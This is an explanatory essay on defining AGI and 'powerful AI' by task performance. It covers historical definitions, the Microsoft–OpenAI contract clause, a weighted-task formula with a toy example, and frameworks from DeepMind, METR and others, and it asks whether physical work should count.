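# Defining AGI and powerful AI by task performance, and whether physical work raises the bar

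## What AGI, human-level AI and powerful AI mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with human-level or better ability across a wide range of tasks. "General" distinguishes it from narrow systems, such as a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. "Human-level AI" is a looser term for much the same thing, but it emphasizes how well a system performs more than how many kinds of tasks it can do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that surpasses top human experts in most fields and works through a computer, without a body of its own.

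None of these terms has a settled meaning, partly because people weigh a system's level of ability and its breadth differently. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes this view in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), and concludes that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness doesn't call even today's far stronger models AGI, because they need the entire internet to learn what they know. So when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close with its new model Astra, the importance of the news depended on the reader's definition.

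### Tasks, occupations and bodies

Most definitions in use are task-based, meaning they judge a system by which tasks it performs well enough and ignore how it works inside. The main reason is that nobody agrees on what intelligence is. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She notes that different abilities can conflict, as in young children, who learn fast but plan badly. People can check whether a system can prepare a correct tax return without settling that dispute. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind for grading AI systems, gave the magazine a similar reason for focusing on what an AI can do and leaving how it does it to separate research.

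A weakness of this approach is that real tasks are messy, so people use tests instead, and a test can be a poor substitute. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warns that a machine that scores well on the bar exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could.

Distinguishing tasks from occupations helps in reading any task-based definition. A task is a single piece of work with a result that someone can check. An occupation, such as nurse or plumber, is a bundle of tasks. A nurse updates records, explains treatments, draws blood and turns patients over in bed. A system that did only the first two, even better than any human, could not take over the occupation. Counting tasks can therefore give a very different result from counting occupations. If ten occupations each consist of ten tasks, and one task in each occupation needs hands, a system that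 does all the others performs 90 per cent of the tasks but can take over none of the occupations.

A cognitive task is one whose result depends on thinking and communicating, and which a person can do through a computer. A physical task requires moving or handling things, or being in a particular place. Lifeguarding is physical even though it mostly involves watching, because the lifeguard has to be at the pool. Remote work, which a person can do from anywhere with a computer and a connection, is therefore a rough stand-in for cognitive work.

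Software only produces signals, so to move anything it needs actuators, such as the motors in a robot's joints, which turn signals into motion. A person can also supply the signals by controlling the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Loading a dishwasher through a robot arm in another city is remote work if judged by the worker's location, but it is still a physical task by the definitions above because the dishes have to move. Engineers can also use teleoperation to find the cause of a failure. If a person can clean a kitchen through a given robot but software controlling the same robot cannot, the motors are good enough and the problem is in the software.

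### How the body dropped out of the definition

The idea of leaving the body out is older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he saw no way to answer the question from the ordinary meaning of its words, short of taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

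Turing counted it as an advantage that the game drew a "fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players. They may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. With physical abilities excluded, he could make the testable forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

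Turing excluded physical abilities from the imitation game because he was asking whether machines can think. Skin and muscle have little bearing on that question, so leaving them out barely weakens the test. Whether machines could replace a workforce is a different question, and practical demonstrations are a large part of answering it.

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper for a conference talk, Mark Gubrud (1997) worried about arms races between states with self-replicating factories and automated forces. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as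 long as they could "replace human brains" in tasks ranging from running a mine or a factory to piloting an airplane and planning a battle.

It is unclear whether this definition includes physical work. Mines and factories involve physical work, and Gubrud's argument about arms races requires production without people. But he refers to "brains", and some jobs need more than a brain. A pilot mostly contributes control because an aeroplane already has actuators, while a miner or a fitter also works with their hands. Gubrud wrote that automation had always lacked a general replacement for the human brain, which suggests that he wanted physical results and assumed the machinery would be available.

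Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the term to the mid-20th century. Gubrud's paper is a firmer starting point, because it contains both the term and a definition. The ambition is certainly older, and popular versions of it included physical tasks. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare and tell jokes, but also grease a car and have a fight. A later "coffee test", which people often credit to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

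The term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s. According to Mitchell, it spread in reaction to projects like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, because some researchers thought their field had become too focused on single games and wanted to return to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" used to separate colleagues who did meaningful work from those who did not.

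According to Mitchell, as reported in Scientific American, the meaning of AGI then narrowed because progress in robotics was slow. Computers did complex mathematics with ease, while most robots could not fold laundry or twist a doorknob (known as Moravec's paradox). Once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI left out the physical world. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News gives the same cause and adds that many people then narrowed the definition further, to only the "economically valuable" part of what a person does at a computer.

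These are the impressions of informed observers, and nobody in either article has counted definitions year by year. The sequence was probably less tidy than it sounds. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, for instance, refers to "most economically valuable work" and does not limit the work to computers. But the narrowing is visible in how people repeat that phrase. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive tasks", a limit that is not in the Charter. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes both Gubrud and the Charter, then defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. It describes robots that can do virtually all physical tasks as something that AGI might lead to later.

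If Mitchell is right, people dropped physical work from the definition because engineers found it hard, not because anyone had shown that it takes no intelligence. That is a reason to be suspicious of the narrower meaning but not enough to reject it, since Turing argued for leaving the body out long before the setbacks in robotics.

### A contract that depended on the word

For almost seven years, a good deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing power in exchange for access only to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It contains the Charter's definition almost word for word, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026): "a highly autonomous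 system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI gave the six members of its nonprofit board the power to decide when AGI had been achieved, and once they declared it, Microsoft's licences would not extend to it, VentureBeat reported. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

A later agreement, from 2023, apparently tied AGI to profit. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a report by The Information, which cited documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarizes the same report and says the profit condition was added to the older test of outperforming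 humans. Either way, the threshold is a strange measure of ability, because a system that did every human job might miss it if competitors drove prices down, while a merely useful product with a billion paying customers might meet it.

In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, but other terms still depended on AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* put that share at about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue.

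The announcement named no test for the panel to apply, and the heads of the two companies held very different views of AGI. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said earlier that year that the real benchmark was a world economy growing at 10 per cent. Altman had also called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder noted, while contracts worth billions still depended on it. Reuters compares the situation with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pass hurricane risk to investors. Early versions had vague triggers, and after one storm in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the contract covered. The industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a given place, but AGI has no comparable measure.

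On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, OpenAI announced new terms in a statement that does not mention AGI. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. The term may still appear in other deals. Before the April change, Reuters cited a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on the company either going public or achieving AGI.

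If the clause had ever reached a panel or a court, physical work would have been an obvious point of dispute. Builders, cooks and nurses do economically valuable work. If their work counts, whether software alone could outperform humans at "most" economically valuable work depends on how much of that work is physical. If only cognitive tasks count, as in Fortune's paraphrase, OpenAI could have claimed AGI with software alone and stopped paying Microsoft.

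The same disagreement arises, with no money at stake, over whether a system that beats people at everything done on a computer but cannot clean a kitchen is AGI. Such a system might plan a restaurant's menu, negotiate with its suppliers and design a better dishwasher than any engineer has, but break the glasses whenever someone puts it in charge of a robot. It would easily qualify under METR's usage but fall short of the machine that Minsky predicted. Turing would probably have considered the broken glasses irrelevant.

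## The parts of a definition based on tasks

Defining AGI by tasks involves several separate choices, and most definitions settle only some of them. These choices determine, for example, whether a system that can run a restaurant's business but breaks its glasses counts as AGI. The best-known definition, from OpenAI's Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Willison, the text has stayed the same since at least March 2019. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define the term.

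### The Charter's wording

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify a level of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes autonomy as a system's capacity to operate without external guidance, which is a matter of degree. Suppose a system writes excellent software, but only if an engineer first splits the project into small pieces and then checks each one. The engineer has done part of the work, even though the system wrote all the code. A tester can account for this by adding the cost of the engineer's time to the system's cost, so that a system that needs a lot of help counts as expensive.

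The Charter's "outperform" is stricter than "match". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts the Charter with a common view, which Microsoft has described, that AGI arrives when an AI can match human performance at all tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a definition close to the Charter's but drops the word "autonomous" and requires only performance "at or above human level". Under any of these definitions, someone has to decide what to measure. If a system drafts better contracts than a lawyer on average but invents a clause in one contract out of fifty, whether it outperforms the lawyer depends on how much that one contract matters.

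"Humans" could mean the average adult, the typical person who does the job for a living, or the best expert in the world. Most adults can't read a medical scan, so it's easy to beat the average adult at it. The standard also depends on which tools, if any, the humans have. A translator with a language model sets a very different standard from one with a dictionary.

"Most" means more than half, but that could be more than half of all tasks, working hours or wages. The word also doesn't guarantee breadth, because a system could in principle pass one half by mastering a few very large industries. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that the Charter's definition, unlike many others, does not explicitly emphasise generality.

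"Economically valuable" involves a value judgement. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the phrase treats other kinds of work as less valuable. If wages measure value, cooking a meal in a restaurant counts as valuable work, but not when a parent cooks the same meal at home.

Finally, the word "work" includes physical labour, which is hard to separate from cognitive labour. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does. For a plumber, this includes interpreting sights and sounds, choosing a plan and deciding on each action from second to second, which leaves only the purely physical part. Under a narrower definition that counts only work that can be done through a computer as cognitive, nearly all plumbing is physical.

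### A general form

One formula can hold most of these choices. List the tasks that count, which together form the basket, and number them from 1 to $n$. A system qualifies if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,x_i \ \ge\ T$$

The weight $w_i$ is the share of the whole that task $i$ makes up, and the weights add up to 1. The value of $x_i$ is 1 if the system passes task $i$ and 0 if it does not, so the sum is the total weight of the tasks that the system passes. $T$ is the threshold, which is just over 0.5 for "most" and exactly 1 for "every". The system passes task $i$ if

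$$s_i \ge h_i \quad \text{and} \quad c_i \le k\,b_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the system's performance and $h_i$ is the performance of the comparator, the human standard the system has to meet. If the definition uses the word "outperform", $s_i$ has to be greater than $h_i$. The system's cost is $c_i$, the human's cost is $b_i$, and $k$ is the highest multiple of the human's cost that the definition allows. With $k = 1$, the system may cost no more than the person.

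*A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022) quotes an earlier definition by Davidson that specifies nearly all the symbols. Davidson's definition requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The basket contains only cognitive tasks, the comparator is the best human at each task, $k$ is 1, and $T$ is so close to 1 that the weights hardly matter. The Charter puts $T$ just over one half and suggests that the weights should reflect economic value, but it gives no comparator more exact than "humans" and no $k$.

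Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses almost the same condition to define breadth. A system has to reach a set level of performance, with at least a set probability, on a task drawn at random, while staying within limits on computing power, memory and time. Each task's weight is its probability of being drawn. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead measures progress by the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of a system's expected performance across all computable tasks or some other very broad set. Because this score is an average, excellent translation can make up for very poor cleaning. The formula above gives no extra credit for exceeding the required level on a task, so it is a better fit for questions about replacing workers, where doing one task very well doesn't get another one done.

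The formula also leaves out how many copies of a system people can afford to run. Davidson distinguishes AI that could perform a task, which requires only one copy, from AI that could automate it, which requires enough copies to replace everyone who now does the task. For both, he also requires that adapting a workplace to the AI be profitable and that organisations be able to do it within a year if they prioritise it.

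### A town with ten tasks

In a made-up example, a town's whole economy consists of ten tasks, which together take 100 hours and pay $3,000 in wages each week. An AI system without a body can do the first six tasks, each for less than a human's wage.

| Task | Hours | Hourly wage (dollars) | Share of wages | Beats median worker | Beats best expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 12 | 20 | 8% | yes | yes |
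| Bookkeeping | 8 | 30 | 8% | yes | yes |
| Writing software | 8 | 60 | 16% | yes | yes |
| Translating | 5 | 36 | 6% | yes | yes |
| Drafting contracts | 4 | 75 | 10% | yes | no |
| Reading medical scans | 3 | 80 | 8% | yes | no |
| Caring for patients | 20 | 24 | 16% | no | no |
| Cooking | 15 | 18 | 9% | no | no |
| Cleaning | 15 | 14 | 7% | no | no |
| Repairing houses | 10 | 36 | 12% | no | no |

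With the median worker as the comparator, "most" as the threshold and $k = 1$, whether the system is AGI depends on how the tasks are weighted. If every task has the same weight, the system passes 60 per cent of the basket and is AGI. If tasks are weighted by hours, it passes 40 per cent and is not AGI. If they are weighted by wages, it passes 56 per cent and is AGI, because desk work in this town pays better than physical work.

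Counting tasks is the least reliable of these methods, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the work. Cleaning could just as well be four tasks: floors, windows, bathrooms and kitchens. The town would then have thirteen tasks and the system would still pass six, so its score would fall from 60 to 46 per cent even though neither the system nor the town had changed.

If the wage weights stay the same but the comparator becomes the best expert, the system no longer passes the tasks on contracts or medical scans, its score falls from 56 to 38 per cent, and it stops being AGI. A change in cost can have the same effect. If computing became so expensive that the system's software cost more than a programmer's, the score against the median worker would fall to 40 per cent, even though the software would be as good as before. Raising $k$ to 2 would make the system AGI again, as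 long as it cost less than twice as much as the programmer.

If "most" becomes "every", the system fails under all three sets of weights. Failing at cleaning is enough to disqualify it, however little cleaners earn. Without the four physical tasks, the system gets a perfect score against the median worker. So in this town, the decision about whether to include physical work matters more under a strict threshold, because the physical tasks then always determine the result, whereas under "most" they do so only if their weight is large enough.

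These reversals do not depend on the invented numbers. Majumdar proves that for any system that does better at some tasks than at others, there are two sets of weights and a pass mark that give opposite verdicts. To show this, Majumdar puts all the weight on a task that the system does well, then all of it on one that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two results. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can overturn a verdict, but this holds only for a system that barely passes. The proof itself moves more weight onto a failed task than the definition allows for failures. In the toy town, moving about 11 per cent of the total weight evenly from all the tasks onto cleaning would lower the wage score from 56 per cent to one half. A system that started at 95 per cent would stay above one half until the shift reached 47 per cent. If a system passes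 by a wide margin, people can therefore agree that it is AGI while disagreeing about the exact weights.

### How long the human gets

How well a person does a task depends partly on how long they have. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) therefore calls a system a t-AGI if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts who are given time t. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in images and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams, diagnose patients and give legal opinions, and a one-month AGI has to write large software applications and make new scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI has to beat people at practically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts.

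The time limit applies only to the human. Ngo expected that any system able to do a task would almost always need only a negligible fraction of the world's computing power to do it. He compares systems with experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so we learn little when a system beats "most humans" at chess or programming. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together for a year.

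Steven Byrnes, who replied to the post, doubted that the length of a task is a good guide to its difficulty. He noted that a leading physicist can answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only because of many years of earlier thought. He also thought that working out how to design a new kind of laser sensor would be far harder for AI than summarising a 10,000-page book, though each takes a person a month, because the sensor work requires building a new set of concepts. Ngo answered that the month of research should be the task, and that testing an AI on the expert's specialised questions afterwards would be unfair. He agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise assume.

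METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures something similar. It estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) more than doubled the number of long tasks, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. A 12-hour horizon also does not make a model a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, because succeeding half the time on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, is a much lower standard than beating most experts at most cognitive tasks.

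### A basket that moves

Weighting tasks by economic value is also a problem because AI changes the values. Suppose the toy town hands over the first six tasks to the system, which does them for a tenth of the old price. If the town buys as much of everything as before, spending on these tasks falls from 1,680 dollars a week to 168, while spending on the four physical tasks stays at 1,320. The system's tasks now make up 11 per cent of all spending. If current spending is the measure of value, the system met the Charter's definition of AGI before anyone used it but no longer does, although it has taken over every task it can do. The town would have to buy nearly eight times as much translation, software and so on to bring the share back to one half.

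Economists call this pattern the Baumol effect. When some things become cheap to produce, the things that still take human time make up a growing share of spending. If software takes over desk work first, the work that stays valuable will be largely physical. A definition with current weights would then require increasing physical ability, even if its wording stayed the same.

The usual solution is to fix the basket of tasks in a particular year. Davidson weights each cognitive task by its economic value in 2020, so a task that AI makes almost free keeps its original weight. Fixed weights also allow a rough conversion into money. World output was about 100 trillion dollars a year and about half of it went to workers, so AI that could do a fifth of their work would be worth roughly 10 trillion dollars a year. Davidson notes that this estimate is a little high because many tasks are partly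 physical.

A fixed basket of tasks gets out of date, though. Farming once employed more than half of all workers in England. If tasks are weighted as they were then, modern farm machinery comes close to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, even though it isn't AGI. With today's weights, the same machinery hardly counts, despite how much it changed the economy. A fixed basket also leaves out tasks that don't exist yet. One reader of Ngo's post argued that people would still have a role in the economy if an AI could do every current job but couldn't learn new ones. The best compromise is probably to use a basket from just before AI began to change prices, and to test separately how well the system learns unfamiliar work.

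### Is the term too vague to use?

With so many choices left open, some researchers doubt that "AGI" means anything definite. Majumdar argues that "human level" has no well-defined reference point. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or a way to combine abilities into one score. People are also not fully general, since they are adapted to a narrow range of situations and fail at large sums that any computer can do.

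Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a more practical case in a 2026 essay. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away but spreads out in all directions once you are inside it. While AI was weak, the differences between definitions hardly mattered, because every version of AGI was a long way off. Abilities have since improved very unevenly, so today's systems meet some definitions and fall far short of others. If progress had been even, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner points to claims in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while other serious people still thought it was a decade or more away. OpenAI alone has used at least two definitions, the Charter's and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford researcher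 says a common mistake in forecasting is to use the same words for very different things.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined how much the choice of definition affects whether current systems count as AGI. It tested the claim that they do because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on performance, but failed under those based on psychological test profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The author did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute, but it is hard to deny that different definitions lead to different verdicts.

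A fully specified definition avoids much of this criticism. "The median paid translator in 2025, with a dictionary and one hour" provides the reference point that "human level" may lack. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined, not false, until someone states the tasks, weights, performance measure and budget. One participant in the discussion of *AGI is Here* makes the same point against the idea of a cloud, arguing that a test requiring a system to beat 50 per cent of human participants at every task the testers can define has a yes-or-no answer. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a response to Toner, adds that more specific terms make a claim easier to prove wrong.

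This reply works better for tests and contracts than for public debate, where hardly anyone will state a basket, a comparator and a cost limit each time they use the word. Toner quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that people stop paying attention when they hear phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks", and interpret them in very different ways. Precise definitions also wouldn't end the argument about when powerful systems will arrive. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters, but that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions when they use the same definition.

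Toner prefers to name the specific event someone expects to change the world. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, AI that adapts as well as people do, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. These milestones differ greatly in how much physical work they involve. Much of AI research takes place on computers, whereas an AI that did not need humans would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories.

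## Definitions that count only cognitive work

Most definitions of AGI leave out physical work, such as that done in mines and power stations. They differ on how good a system has to be, which people it has to match, and what counts as cognitive work. Some include more physical work than they first appear to.

### Google DeepMind's grid

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and built a grid for grading AI systems. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, where a system is either narrow, meaning it does a clearly limited task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it does "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills.

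| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator | people doing small jobs online |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
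| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues consider this level the closest to many earlier definitions of AGI, but they place the definition in OpenAI's Charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. The grid sets no cost limit, and a system qualifies if it can do the tasks, even if legal or social obstacles prevent its use.

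This specifies what a system is compared with, but not what share of the tasks it must pass. Morris and colleagues describe the levels in terms of "most" cognitive tasks, but they expect the pass mark for a future test to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100, because no individual person can do everything either. A system that passed 60 per cent of the tasks would satisfy the first wording but not the second.

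Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. They do require that a system be able to learn new tasks and ask for help when it needs to. They offer little argument for leaving physical tasks out, beyond noting that most definitions already do so and that robots seem to lag behind software. The second point fits Mitchell's account, in Scientific American, of how AGI lost its connection with the physical world. Both are weak reasons for the exclusion. Language models in 2023 were also poor at mathematics, which Morris and colleagues included even though they rated the models' ability at the Emerging level.

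They are more careful about the related question of whether an AI needs a body to learn enough about the world to do some cognitive tasks. If it does, developing AGI will involve robots, but the finished system would still not have to do physical work to qualify.

The grid has no place for the bonus for physical ability, because a system is either narrow or general and the general column mentions only non-physical tasks. Lassiter and Bent report a similar complaint by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality for AI agents instead of two. The narrow column can include physical skills, though, and Morris and colleagues would probably put a car that can drive itself anywhere at level 4 or 5 in that column.

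They also suspect that OpenAI never meant its Charter to require robots, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since the Charter came out three years before the closure and a company can close a division for many reasons.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It measures this using ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is AGI.

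| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is split into narrower ones, each worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points: 4 for induction (working out a hidden rule), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 scored 7, losing half the points for induction and the point for adapting. The framework specifies tasks but no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may disagree.

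These scores are out of date, but Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the same two models on the project's website in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would score higher, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks on every ability. Todd also doubted that 100 points would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

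The total can hide serious weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points but none for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. A different way of averaging could also change the total sharply. If a grader multiplied the ten results together and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero, because it scored zero for storing memories.

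"A Definition of AGI" excludes motor skills and touch to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". It counts physical tasks towards a separate term, "Replacement AI", which means AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people.

Excluding physical abilities makes little difference to a weak system's score but determines whether a very strong system qualifies as AGI. If a grader added motor skills and touch as an eleventh ability with the same weight as the others, and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to 52 per cent. A system with full marks on the original ten but zero on the eleventh would fall from 100 to 91 per cent and would no longer qualify as AGI.

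### Motor control returns to the list

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that earlier tests don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

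The framework produces no overall score. Testers give the same tasks, instructions and tools to the AI and to a large sample of people, then report what percentage of the people the AI beats on each faculty. The sample represents all adults with at least an upper secondary education. They are usually easier to beat than the skilled adults in the 2023 grid, since most people who have finished school can't, for instance, draft a contract. Under the framework, a system that scores below the human median on one or more faculties has a significant cognitive weakness.

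Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, worked on both Google DeepMind papers. Yet the new list of cognitive abilities includes motor control, which it places under generation, next to pressing keys and moving a mouse. Burnell and colleagues define motor control as the ability to control "a body or robotic actuators". They mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature as useful for cooking or manufacturing, but leave these senses out of the detailed list because it is unclear how much they matter to intelligence.

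A system without motor control might still beat the human median on generation, depending on how testers combine the separate results, which Burnell and colleagues leave open. If testers take a simple average, excellent writing and speech could make up for the lack of motor control.

### Typical people or the full range

According to Burnell and colleagues, Legg coined "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as a book title. Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He now calls a system at that level "minimal AGI". The word "typically" keeps the standard low, since people don't typically discover laws of physics or write great novels.

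Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reserves the term AGI for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues similarly write that a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" would be a historic milestone. The full range includes the rare abilities of great scientists and composers, so a system could do everything an ordinary office worker does and still fall short. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is less specific about which people a system must match. His definition, as Todd quotes it, requires the system to match people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do".

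### A country of geniuses and a remote worker

Amodei avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. In October 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described "powerful AI" as a model with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
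- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design new ones for itself.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow software or the physical world may hold them back.
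- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This standard is much higher than Legg's because it requires beating the best people, not just matching typical ones. It also covers speed and the number of copies, which most definitions of AGI ignore.

In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House advice on AI policy that included a list of four properties, shorter than the one in Amodei's essay. The essay had an item that began with the lack of a body. In its place, the submission listed an ability "to interface with the physical world" by controlling laboratory equipment, robotic systems and manufacturing tools through digital connections. The submission also set a slightly lower standard for intellect, because "matching or exceeding" a Nobel Prize winner was enough.

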